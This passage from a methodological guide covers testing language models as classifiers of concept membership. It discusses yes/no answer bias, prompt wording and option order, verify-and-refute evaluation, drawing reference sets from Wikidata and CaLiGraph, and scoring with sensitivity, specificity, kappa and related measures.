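A positive score means the model rejects more readily when it has to write "no". When the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

Adding an "unanswerable" option usually reduced this leaning. On questions GPT-4o didn't know the answer to, where the correct answer was "yes", it changed 62 per cent of its "no" answers and 34 per cent of its "yes" answers. But the option also led models to change some correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B changed 60 per cent of its correct "no" answers to questions it had known, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4o. Putting relevant text in the prompt also reduced the leaning, which is encouraging for Allen's method because the method supplies a description. Reasoning before answering usually increased the leaning.

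Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a strong leaning the other way, toward yes. Fourteen models judged whether feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid. Compared with human labels, most had a sensitivity above 96 per cent and a specificity below 25 per cent. This leaning was hard to see in overall accuracy, because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid and a judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the fourteen had a specificity of 19.2 per cent. Rejecting feedback whenever four models called it invalid raised specificity to 30.9 per cent, with a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent.

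These findings can all hold if models lean in different directions, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". The task probably matters too. A model needs to know a fact to confirm it, but needs to find a mistake to reject a piece of feedback. When it doesn't know the fact or finds no mistake, it may default to the other answer, which is "no" for the factual question and "valid" for the feedback. None of these studies tested that explanation, but if it is right, "Does this body meet every condition?" and "Does this body fail any condition?" would push a model's verdicts in opposite directions.

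### The word, its position and the verdict

In a yes/no question, changing the verdict also changes the word used to express it and often that word's place in the list of options. An earlier study of sentiment, *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), separated the word from the verdict by letting "yes", "no" or an arbitrary letter stand for "positive". The models leaned toward negative judgements and also preferred the word "no".

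Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated all three effects using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million trials. The questions asked whether a model approved of an action or opposed it. The options appeared in either order, and some questions used neutral labels such as A and B instead of "yes" and "no". Huang measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1.

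With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a shift of −0.91 toward "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, with almost no leaning toward affirming or rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed nearly unbiased in the yes/no format, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned by 0.42 toward affirming what the question proposed. In the yes/no format, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out this leaning. A test that only reverses the question would not have detected it.

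Reasoning reduced both effects. It cut Sonnet 4.5's shift by 0.70, and Luna's leaning toward yes fell to 0.22 as its reasoning effort rose. Song and colleagues found something different, but they tested much older models on factual questions.

Huang also found that the bias was largest where a model was close to undecided. A simple formula describes the pattern:

*p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) and *p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

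For concept membership, *p*₊ and *p*₋ would be the probabilities of a positive verdict under a wording that favours it and one that doesn't. θ is how strongly the model favours membership apart from the wording, *m* is the effect of the wording, and *s* sets how gradually the answer changes as θ moves. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two wordings give positive verdicts 73 and 27 per cent of the time. If it strongly favours membership (θ = 0.8), they give 99 and 95 per cent. A test for leanings therefore needs borderline entities, because a model may give steady answers about Jupiter and still lean heavily towards one answer for bodies that are hard to classify.

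A leaning need not make a model worse at telling members from non-members. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to discriminate, *d*′, from the threshold for saying yes, *c*. With *z* for the function that turns a probability into a position on the normal curve:

*d*′ = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(1 − specificity)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(sensitivity) + *z*(1 − specificity)]

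The study manipulated the models' response bias in 14 usable comparisons. The models' threshold (*c*) shifted reliably in all 14, while their ability to discriminate (*d*′) shifted reliably in only 3. Changing the order of the options moved *c* by 0.78 on average and *d*′ by 0.16.

A shift of 0.78 is large. A model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 84 per cent has a *d*′ of 2 and a *c* of 0. If *c* rises to 0.78 and *d*′ stays the same, sensitivity falls to 59 per cent and specificity rises to 96 per cent. Someone could largely undo the shift by choosing a new cut-off, but only if they had graded scores and some labelled entities rather than just the verdicts.

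### Paraphrase, order and repetition

Rewording an instruction can change a model's accuracy as well as its leaning toward yes or no. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had graduate students write new instructions for standard tasks. Average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with these instructions than with wordings from the models' training, depending on the model. Mamaev and colleagues found that rewording still changes some of the verdicts of newer models.

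Reversing a statement should reverse the answer. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares answers to questionnaire items worded in opposite directions, such as statements that one is outgoing and statements that one is not. People who agreed more with one set tended to agree less with the other, with a correlation of −0.82. Across language models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other.

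The order of the options matters most for weak models. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping two answers changed which one the small model Qwen3-1.7B preferred in 32.0 per cent of cases, compared with 14.7 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model.

Votes from repeated runs are strongly correlated. The same study estimated the correlation at 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. By the standard formula, *n* votes with correlation ρ carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes, so ten votes with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Repetition is still useful for measuring random variation, which researchers have to subtract when they test the effect of wording.

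### How to look for these effects

The user should choose a sample with plenty of borderline entities and run the following tests, changing one thing at a time:

1. Run the original prompt twice and count the verdicts that change.
2. Reverse the question. "Is it not a planet?" is a poor choice because a "yes" could mean either thing, so it is better to ask "Is it true that the body is not a planet?"
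3. Swap the order in which the prompt lists the options.
4. Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, and swap which label stands for which answer.
5. Reword the instruction in several ways that keep its meaning.

For the reversed question, suppose 200 bodies give these results.

| "Is it a planet?" | "Is it true that it is not a planet?" | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 70 |
| no | yes | 100 |
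| yes | yes | 6 |
| no | no | 24 |

The model gave the same answer twice for 30 bodies, or 15 per cent of the sample, and each of these pairs is incoherent. If repeating the original prompt changes 4 per cent of the verdicts, the reversal accounts for roughly 11 of those 15 points. Since "no" twice is four times as common as "yes" twice, the model leans toward "no". The neutral labels help to show whether this comes from the word "no" itself or from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. Coherent answers can still be wrong, so these tests don't replace a reference set.

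Another way to reduce the leaning is to avoid the yes/no format. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, then had a second model record which option each had chosen. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the responses. Allen's two calls would come close to Huang's method if the first prompt were neutral and the second only recorded the rationale's conclusion. Models can also compare two items. Hu and Levy, in *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*, found that models showed more of their knowledge of grammar when they compared two sentences than when they judged each one alone. A comparison can rank bodies by how well they fit a definition, but it doesn't set a cutoff for which ones qualify.

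### Asking whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted

An incoherent pair of answers may come from a leaning toward "yes" or "no". But two "no" answers may also mean that the model has grounds for neither answer, and two "yes" answers may mean that it has grounds for both. *Bilateral evaluation* allows for both of these cases. Allen and four colleagues set it out in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, published in 2025 and extended in 2026.

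One prompt asks the model whether it can verify a claim, and the reply must end in "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". A separate prompt asks whether it can refute the claim, and the reply must end in "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". The program sends each prompt three times and takes the majority answer. It writes the results as a pair ⟨*u*, *v*⟩, where *u* is *t* (true) if the model verified the claim and *f* (false) if it could not, and *v* records refutation in the same way. The value *e* marks replies that contain neither phrase, but no such replies occurred in the tests.

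| Pair | Verified? | Refuted? | Meaning | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨*t*, *f*⟩ | yes | no | Grounds only for the claim | Record "positive" |
| ⟨*f*, *t*⟩ | no | yes | Grounds only against it | Record "negative" |
| ⟨*t*, *t*⟩ | yes | yes | Grounds for both, a "glut" | Look for conflicting facts or two readings of the definition |
| ⟨*f*, *f*⟩ | no | no | Grounds for neither, a "gap" | Find more information |

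The paper's examples include "Penguins are birds", which the model verified and could not refute, and "Penguins fly", which it refuted and could not verify. Bilateral evaluation differs from reversing a yes/no question because failing to verify a claim doesn't count as refuting it.

Allen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half of them with wrong answers. One set came from GPQA, a benchmark of expert-level science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They used three flagship models and three smaller ones, each with three styles of prompt. For comparison, they also asked the same models in a single question whether each answer was true or false.

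Bilateral evaluation raised macro-F1 by an average of 6.2 points but gave a definite verdict on only about 54 per cent of the items. It used 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens as the single question and took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

Gluts were more common than gaps overall. When prompted to reason step by step without examples, the GPT models produced gluts on 59 per cent of the SimpleQA items and the Claude models on only 20 per cent. Allen and colleagues' detailed results, averaged here over the two models in each family, show that the glut rate depends heavily on the questions and the prompt, though they present differences like this one between GPT and Claude as characteristic of the model families.

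| Family | SimpleQA, reasoning prompt | SimpleQA, short prompt | GPQA, reasoning prompt | GPQA, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59% | 10% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama | 53% | 11% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude | 20% | 4% | 48% | 16% |

On GPQA, the gap between the families nearly disappears. The short prompts, which asked only whether the answer was correct or could be refuted, produced far fewer gluts on both sets. The reasoning prompts were deliberately one-sided. The verification prompt told the model to look for supporting evidence and not for faults, and the refutation prompt told it to build a case against the answer. A model that follows both instructions can easily contradict itself. Many of the gluts probably came from the prompts, though the paper attributes them to contradictions in the model's knowledge.

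### Comparing the scores fairly

The gain of 6.2 points comes from comparing scores on different sets of items. The single question was scored on practically every item, whereas bilateral evaluation left out the items on which it reached no definite verdict. Those items were probably harder than average, so leaving them out would raise almost any method's score.

A rough check is to replace each missing verdict with a coin toss. Half of the items in each set are true, so a coin would be right about half the time, and macro-F1 should be close to accuracy. The last column of the table gives the resulting score, coverage × F1 + (1 − coverage) × 0.5.

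| Test set | Models | Bilateral macro-F1 | Coverage | Single-question macro-F1 | Bilateral with coin tosses (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | flagship | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 | 0.617 |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.608 | 50.4% | 0.559 | 0.554 |
| SimpleQA | flagship | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.624 | 49.9% | 0.570 | 0.562 |

In all four rows, the estimate is slightly below the single question's score. The published averages are therefore consistent with bilateral evaluation being no more accurate than the single question on the items it answers. It may only be setting aside items on which the models do little better than chance. That would still be useful, because a person could review those items, but other methods may find them with less computation.

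A fair comparison would also let the model abstain when it is asked a single question. Its confidence could be measured by word probabilities or by the share of repeated runs that agree. For the flagship models on GPQA, the researcher would keep the 58.9 per cent of single-question verdicts with the highest confidence and compare their score with bilateral evaluation's 0.699. Repeating this at several levels of coverage would show whether the result depends on one cut-off. Both methods should have the same token budget. The researcher could also score the single-question verdicts on exactly the items that bilateral evaluation answered. If the scores matched, bilateral evaluation would be selecting easier items without judging them better. Allen and colleagues argue that their method improves on confidence thresholds because models' confidence scores are unreliable, but they do not report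 a test against such a threshold.

Abstentions can also distort a count. On GPQA, the flagship models reached ⟨*t*, *f*⟩ on 21.1 per cent of the items and ⟨*f*, *t*⟩ on 37.8 per cent. Someone counting only these definite verdicts would estimate that about 36 per cent of the answers were correct, but half of them were.

### Using bilateral evaluation for concepts

GPQA and SimpleQA test whether a model knows facts, not whether it can apply a definition, so we can only infer that bilateral evaluation would help a model judge whether something falls under a concept. The closest evidence in the paper is a demonstration with claims that put a drug in a category, such as "Valium is non-addictive". The researchers added false rules to a database about medicines, including one that made every opioid non-addictive, and GPT-4o contradicted all 25 conclusions that followed from that rule. But the errors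 were deliberate and fairly obvious, and GPT-4o judged the claims from the names of the drugs and categories, without definitions.

For the IAU's definition, the user could ask the model whether the description establishes that a body meets every condition, and whether it establishes that the body fails at least one. The brown dwarf would get ⟨*f*, *t*⟩. A planet of another star might get ⟨*t*, *t*⟩ if the model reads "the Sun" loosely for one question and literally for the other, which would alert the user to the ambiguous wording.

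*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) derives the same four results from retrieved passages. A program scores how strongly each passage supports or contradicts a claim, then compares the strongest support and the strongest contradiction with fixed thresholds to label the claim supported, contradicted, contested or unknown. This ties the label to specific passages that a reviewer can read.

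When a definition lists several conditions, the cases a model can neither verify nor refute will mostly be true members. One failed condition refutes membership, but verifying it takes evidence for every condition. If a description shows that a body orbits the Sun and is nearly round, but not whether it has cleared its orbit, a careful model can neither verify nor refute that it is a planet. Counting such cases as negative would lower sensitivity, and leaving them out would make members look rarer than they are.

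## Assembling the reference set

A reference set needs entities whose membership in the concept someone has already recorded. Knowledge graphs are the easiest source, because their contributors have assigned millions of entities to classes.

### Drawing members and non-members

In Wikidata, "instance of" links an entity to a class, and "subclass of" links a class to a broader one. The definition that Allen and Groth use follows these links to build up the extension of a class *c* in steps:

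ext₀(*c*) = {*e* : *e* is an instance of *c*}

extᵢ₊₁(*c*) = extᵢ(*c*) ∪ {*e* : *e* ∈ extᵢ(*c*′) for some direct subclass *c*′ of *c*}

ext(*c*) = ext₀(*c*) ∪ ext₁(*c*) ∪ ext₂(*c*) ∪ …

The first line collects the direct instances, and each later step adds the members already found for the direct subclasses. (The printed version has ext(*c*′) in the second line, which is circular if the hierarchy contains a loop. Wikidata's does: Peng and colleagues found "axiom" under "first principle", "first principle" under "principle", and "principle" under "axiom".)

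In Wikidata's query language, the whole definition is an "instance of" link followed by any number of "subclass of" links. The user has to write this pattern out. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) explains that Wikidata does not infer what follows from its links, so a query for direct instances misses everything filed under a subclass.

Take an invented catalogue of six boats.

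| Boat | Instance of | That class is a subclass of |
|---|---|---|
| Alma | sailing boat | watercraft |
| Bree | sloop | sailing boat |
| Cora | racing sloop | sloop |
| Dora | rowing boat | watercraft |
| Edda | motorboat | watercraft |
| Finn | watercraft | (none) |

For "sailing boat", ext₀ contains only Alma. The next step adds Bree, and the step after that adds Cora, which is two subclass links away. Further steps add nothing, so the extension is Alma, Bree and Cora. The extension of "watercraft" is all six boats.

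To draw a reference set, Allen and Groth pick a class *c* and a broader class *d* directly above it. They sample members from ext(*c*) and non-members from ext(*d*) minus ext(*c*). Here the members are Alma, Bree and Cora, and the non-members are Dora, Edda and Finn. Allen and Groth did this for 20 classes from Wikidata and 19 from CaLiGraph. For each class they sampled 20 members and 20 non-members, or fewer non-members when the broader class had fewer than 20 entities left over.

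A uniform random sample tends to include more items from the larger neighbouring classes. If the leftover watercraft are 9,900 motorboats and 100 rowing boats, a sample of twenty has about an 82% chance of including no rowing boats (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A user who cares about the distinction between sailing and rowing boats should draw a fixed number from each neighbouring class.

### How the non-members set the difficulty

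Suppose a sailing boat is defined as a boat propelled mainly by sail, but a crude classifier doesn't use the definition and answers "positive" whenever a description mentions a sail. Of 100 true sailing boats, 95 have descriptions that mention one. The table shows how this classifier scores with three different groups of 100 non-members.

| Non-members | Wrongly accepted | Correct verdicts, of 200 |
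|---|---|---|
| Songs, bakeries and bridges | 0 | 195 (97.5%) |
| Rowing boats and motorboats, 40 of them with a small auxiliary sail | 40 | 155 (77.5%) |
| Motorboats, all with a small auxiliary sail | 100 | 95 (47.5%) |

Every row uses the same classifier and the same members. Only the last two groups test the word "mainly", which sets the definition's boundary.

Real models show the same pattern with pictures. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested ten small vision-language models on photographs from 1,222 categories, asking whether a named thing was in each one. For a photograph of an aardvark, the wrong names were "stained glass" (drawn at random), "panda" (from the same broad category) and "cougar" (chosen for its similarity). A model got credit for a category only if it answered correctly for all five photographs. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B,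 scored 97.5 per cent on the random names, 92.1 on those from the same broad category and 77.5 on the similar ones. The weakest scored 78.0, 52.2 and 26.6. All ten models scored highest on the random names and lowest on the similar ones.

Allen and Groth's rule usually gives moderately difficult non-members, but their difficulty depends on the class directly above *c*. If that class is very general, such as "physical object", the non-members will be nearly as easy to classify as random ones. For planets, Allen used "substellar object" as the broader class, which kept the non-members fairly similar to planets.

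Members of a sibling class can still be easy to reject if their names show which class they belong to. In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) asked eighteen models whether one category was a type of another, using ten existing classification schemes. Their hard questions replaced the true parent category with one of its siblings. In biology, most models did poorly until the lowest level, then improved suddenly when matching a species to its genus. A species name includes the genus name, as in *Verbascum chaixii*, so a model can answer by comparing the words.

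Plausible falsehoods aren't always harder to reject, either. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements from Wikidata and made them false by swapping in either a random entity or a plausible one. They tested five models in eight languages. In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models rejected the plausible falsehoods at least as often as the random ones. Park and colleagues suggest that nonsensical statements are so unlike the models' training text that the models respond erratically. The models were mostly small and judged general facts without a definition, so this doesn't overturn the result for similar categories. But a user should measure how hard each group of non-members is to reject instead of assuming it.

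The simplest approach is to draw several groups of cases and report the results for each group separately, because a pooled figure depends on how many easy cases the user included. To estimate how the classifier will do on a particular catalogue, the user also needs a random sample of that catalogue, since a set made entirely of near misses will understate the classifier's everyday performance.

### Missing statements

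Finn, the sixth boat, counts as a non-member because the catalogue lists it only as a watercraft, but it may be a sailing boat that no one has yet classified as one. The sampling rule treats a missing statement as false, even though Patel-Schneider and Doğan note that Wikidata is incomplete by design and anyone can add to it. Park and colleagues made the same assumption when they labelled a statement false if Wikidata did not contain it.

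Non-members are safer to draw from a class that is *disjoint* from *c*, meaning that nothing can belong to both. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) found 7,027 pairs of classes that Wikidata declares disjoint. That is few for a database with millions of classes, and most of the declarations concern very specific classes, such as "first Monday of the month". Some are also wrong. Wikidata declared land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft disjoint from one another, but a seaplane is both an aircraft and a watercraft.

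Where no such declaration exists, the user can keep only non-members that have a specific class of their own. This rule keeps Dora and Edda and drops Finn. It may also drop odd cases that have no specific class. Those are often the ones worth testing, so a person should look at them before discarding them.

### Wrong links

Errors in the hierarchy can put entities in the wrong extension even when each entity's own record is correct. In the March 2024 data that Peng and colleagues used, "city" was a subclass of "spatial entity", which was under "geometric object", which was under "mathematical object". A sample of mathematical objects drawn by the recursive rule could therefore include Paris. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found that "Bennifer", the nickname for a celebrity couple, was recorded as an instance of Jennifer Lopez.

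Counts of such errors vary enormously with what researchers count:

- *Unconnected classes.* *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design* (2025) reports that 28,648 of 4,239,608 classes, or 0.7 per cent, have no chain of links to Wikidata's most general class, "entity". A sample drawn from a broad class would miss their members.
- *Contradictions.* Doğan and Patel-Schneider counted 9,951,333 cases in August 2024 in which an entity belonged to two classes declared disjoint. An entity that breaks several declarations counts several times.
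- *Mixed roles.* Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, sampled entities from six fields and found structural faults in at least 40 per cent of them, rising to between 80 and nearly 100 per cent in fields such as genetics and geography.

These figures don't measure the share of wrong membership labels. Zhao and Takeda used a strict rule that flags anything that is both an instance of one meaningful class and a subclass of another, and they warn against using their counts to measure how much of Wikidata is reliable. The rule would probably flag "company", which is an instance of "type of organisation" and a subclass of "organization", although both links are sensible. The ten million contradictions also come from far fewer mistakes. Doğan and Patel-Schneider traced them to 14,480 classes, more than 10,000 of which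 lay under "gene". Wikidata treated "gene" as an abstract sequence but many particular genes as physical things. Correcting the links above "gene" would fix all of those classes at once.

Allen and Groth's review of the cases where GPT-4 and Wikidata disagreed gives a rough idea of the share of wrong labels. The reviewer blamed missing or incorrect statements in Wikidata for 48 of them, or 6 per cent of the roughly 800 labels in the sample. The true share is probably higher, because the review could not catch labels that GPT-4 and Wikidata both got wrong.

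A single bad link can put thousands of entities in the wrong class, so the user should print the chain of links that led to each sampled entity's class. A person can read forty such chains in a few minutes and would easily notice an error like "Paris, city, spatial entity, geometric object, mathematical object".

CaLiGraph has different weaknesses because software builds it from Wikipedia's categories and list pages. For example, the category "Swedish rock musicians" becomes a class whose members are the entities on the category's pages (*The CaLiGraph Ontology as a Challenge for OWL Reasoners*, 2021). This produces very narrow classes. According to *Information Extraction From Co-Occurring Similar Entities* (2021), CaLiGraph had 755,441 classes, compared with 764 in DBpedia, another graph extracted from Wikipedia. Someone classed as an athlete in DBpedia might be an "Olympic field hockey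 player of South Korea" in CaLiGraph.

The name of a narrow class like this nearly defines it, which may be one reason models agreed with CaLiGraph more than with Wikidata. But membership depends on whether an editor put someone on a list and whether the software read the list correctly. The same paper estimates that 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the facts inferred from newly extracted memberships were correct. The inference rules were 95.6 per cent correct, which implies that about nine in ten of the memberships were correct.

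### When the source uses another definition

A label can also be correct by the source's standards but wrong by the definition in the prompt, as with the planets of other stars. Allen's test of "woman" provides another example. It drew its members from Wikidata by looking up each person's recorded sex or gender and accepting "female" or "trans woman". Wikidata also uses "female" for girls, but the definitions from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and the Homosaurus cover only adults. A girl in the sample would therefore be labelled a member, and a model that applied either definition correctly would be marked wrong.

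Before drawing a sample, the user should check whether the source applies each clause of the definition. For the two dictionary-style definitions of "woman", a filter on dates of birth would fix the problem. A filter won't work for Haslanger's definition, because Wikidata has no field for social subordination. The user can still draw candidates from Wikidata, but someone has to label them afresh.

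### Recall instead of judgement

A model trained on an encyclopedia may classify Jupiter as a planet without using either the definition or the description. Agreement with the reference label then reflects memorized training data, and the score will not carry over to entities absent from that data. Allen and Groth's samples are highly vulnerable to this problem because Wikidata and Wikipedia are both public.

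The results from Sun and colleagues suggest that models judge familiar categories more accurately. Their questions contained only the names of categories, so the models had to answer largely from memory. On the hard questions, GPT-4 was right 92 per cent of the time about eBay's product categories, 65 per cent about biological groups and 63 per cent about languages. It answered "I don't know" to 13 per cent of the biology questions and 15 per cent of the language questions, which counted against it. It also scored 92 per cent on a specialised list of diseases. Sun and colleagues suspect that this list appeared often in the models' training data, because insurers use it for billing.

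The quickest way to check for recall is to give the model the entity's name and the concept but no description. If its verdicts still match nearly all the labels, the ordinary test provides little evidence about whether the model can read a description and apply a definition to it.

The user can also choose entities whose facts were first published after the model's training ended, such as newly launched boats or newly discovered planets. The creation date of a Wikidata entry doesn't establish this, because editors constantly create new entries for old things. The model must not have access to web search. New entities tend to have shorter descriptions, so a fair comparison needs older entities with descriptions of similar length.

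Hiding names is another option, but a description can identify an entity without its name. Most models will recognise "a tea clipper built at Dumbarton in 1869 and now in dry dock at Greenwich" as the *Cutty Sark*. After masking the name, the user should ask the model to guess the entity, and remove more details if it guesses correctly. The masked description must keep every fact needed to apply the definition.

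The most informative check changes the fact that decides the verdict. The user takes the description of a real sailing ship, gives the ship an invented name and replaces its masts with a diesel engine. The verdict should change from "positive" to "negative". A model that merely recognises the ship will get the original right and the altered version wrong, so a model should receive credit only when it gets both right. Suppose it is correct about 49 of 50 real ships but only 31 of the altered ones. The difference could be due to recall or to the strangeness of a tea clipper with a diesel engine. To tell these apart, the user can make a third version with an equally odd but irrelevant change, such as a pink hull. If that also changes the verdicts, the model is probably reacting to the strangeness.

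### Labels made for the purpose

Experts who label entities with the definition in front of them can avoid most of these problems. They apply the clauses the user wants to test, and they can record an explicit "no" instead of inferring one from missing information, or mark a case as undecidable. But at three minutes each, 200 entities take one labeller ten hours, and most sets need more than one labeller per entity.

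The user has to decide what the experts may look at. If they see only the description that the model receives, their labels show what a careful reader would conclude from it, whereas if they can look things up, the labels show what is true. Suppose a yacht has both sails and an engine, and its description doesn't say which is the main one. An expert who sees only the description should answer "cannot tell", while one who has the builder's plans may answer "sailing boat". If the model answers "negative", it is wrong according to the plans, but it has followed Allen's prompt, which requires that answer when information is missing. Collecting both labels is worthwhile for at least some entities, because the difference shows how many errors better descriptions would prevent.

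Combining Wikidata with expert labeling often gives the best results for the effort. The user draws candidates from Wikidata, including many from sibling classes, and experts label them under the definition without seeing Wikidata's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels then gives Wikidata's error rate on this concept, which the published counts cannot provide.

### Keeping the set honest

The definition has to be final before labelling starts. If it changes halfway through, the early labels apply to a different concept, and someone has to redo them. Labellers should also work without seeing the model's verdicts or rationales.

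Correcting reference labels requires the same care. *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Sosa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses inconsistencies and disagreements among models to find suspect parts of a knowledge graph. This is a sensible way to choose what people should review, but if the user corrects only the labels that the tested model disputes, the corrections can only raise that model's score. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of undisputed labels, without knowing which labels the model disputed.

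The user should also split the set in two before writing any prompts, using one part for tuning and the other for a single final test. Otherwise the best prompt's score on the set will be partly luck. Suppose a user tries twenty prompts on 100 entities, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 87 per cent on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same entities, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Closely related entities, such as sister ships with nearly identical descriptions, should go in the same part. To claim that a prompt works for many concepts, the user has to test it on concepts that weren't used for tuning.

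In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examine how much freedom these choices give a researcher. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science using 18 models and several prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about 50 per cent. These figures average the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real effect. In 94.4 per cent of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7 per cent.

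This measure of error is strict, because it counts a result as wrong if it moves from just below the threshold for statistical significance to just above it, and false positives were most common near that threshold. The models tested are also much less capable than current ones. But errors occurred even for strong effects and when the models' labels closely matched the human ones. On one task, some combinations with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still gave wrong conclusions half the time. A model that labels 95 per cent of texts correctly can still create a false difference between two groups if most of its mistakes fall in one of them.

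Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and settings in advance and reporting every combination tried, including the ones that failed. For a reference set, the record should also contain:

- the wording of the definition and the date it became final;
- the query, the date of the database copy, and the chain of links for each entity;
- the exact description sent to the model;
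- who gave each label, when, and what they could see;
- every later change to a label, with the reason for it.

The date of the copy matters because the source keeps changing. On 19 July 2024, Patel-Schneider and Doğan removed 113 faulty entries that made things, including several people, instances of themselves. The same query can return different members after an edit like that, so without the date no one could tell whether a new score reflects a better model or a cleaner database.

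## Scoring the verdicts

Once the reference set and the prompt are final, the user runs the classifier on every entity and counts how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs. These counts form a two-by-two table called a *confusion matrix*, and all the usual scores are calculated from it.

### One table, several scores

Suppose an invented catalogue lists 1,000 boats, and experts have labelled 100 of them as sailing boats.

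| | Verdict "positive" | Verdict "negative" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing boat | 90 (TP) | 10 (FN) | 100 |
| Other boat | 45 (FP) | 855 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

TP, FN, FP and TN stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also called recall) | TP/(TP + FN) | 0.90 |
| Specificity | TN/(TN + FP) | 0.95 |
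| Precision | TP/(TP + FP) | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/all | 0.945 |
| F1 for members | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 0.77 |
| F1 for non-members | 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN) | 0.97 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the two F1 scores | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) | 0.74 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.85 |

In the formula for kappa, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, which is the same as accuracy. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often verdicts and labels would match if someone shuffled the verdicts at random among the boats. The labels are 10 per cent positive and the verdicts 13.5 per cent, so

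*p*ₑ = 0.10 × 0.135 + 0.90 × 0.865 = 0.792

κ = (0.945 − 0.792)/(1 − 0.792) = 0.74

The classifier is right about 94.5 per cent of the boats, but a third of those it calls sailing boats are something else. A classifier that never called anything a sailing boat would have an accuracy of 90 per cent, but its kappa and J would both be zero.

### What a balanced set conceals

In Allen's test of the IAU's final definition, GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 planets and rejected 49 of the 50 non-planets. Sensitivity, specificity, precision, accuracy and macro-F1 are all 0.98, and kappa and J are both 0.96. The scores coincide partly because half the labels are positive. This makes chance agreement 0.5 whatever the verdicts are, so kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one, as does J. The kappas Allen reports therefore give no information beyond the percentages of agreement.

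Now suppose the same classifier sorts a catalogue of 10,000 bodies, of which 1 per cent are planets. Of the 100 planets, it accepts 98 and misses 2. Of the 9,900 other bodies, it rejects 9,702 and wrongly accepts 198. Precision is

98/(98 + 198) = 0.33

so two out of three bodies on its list of planets don't belong there. The verdicts are 2.96 per cent positive, which gives

*p*ₑ = 0.01 × 0.0296 + 0.99 × 0.9704 = 0.961

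κ = (0.980 − 0.961)/(1 − 0.961) = 0.49

Because both lists are almost entirely negative, they would agree 96.1 per cent of the time by chance. The classifier can therefore improve on chance by at most 3.9 percentage points, and it improves by 1.9. The next table gives the scores at other prevalences, with sensitivity and specificity fixed at 0.98.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | Macro-F1 | Kappa | J |
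|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

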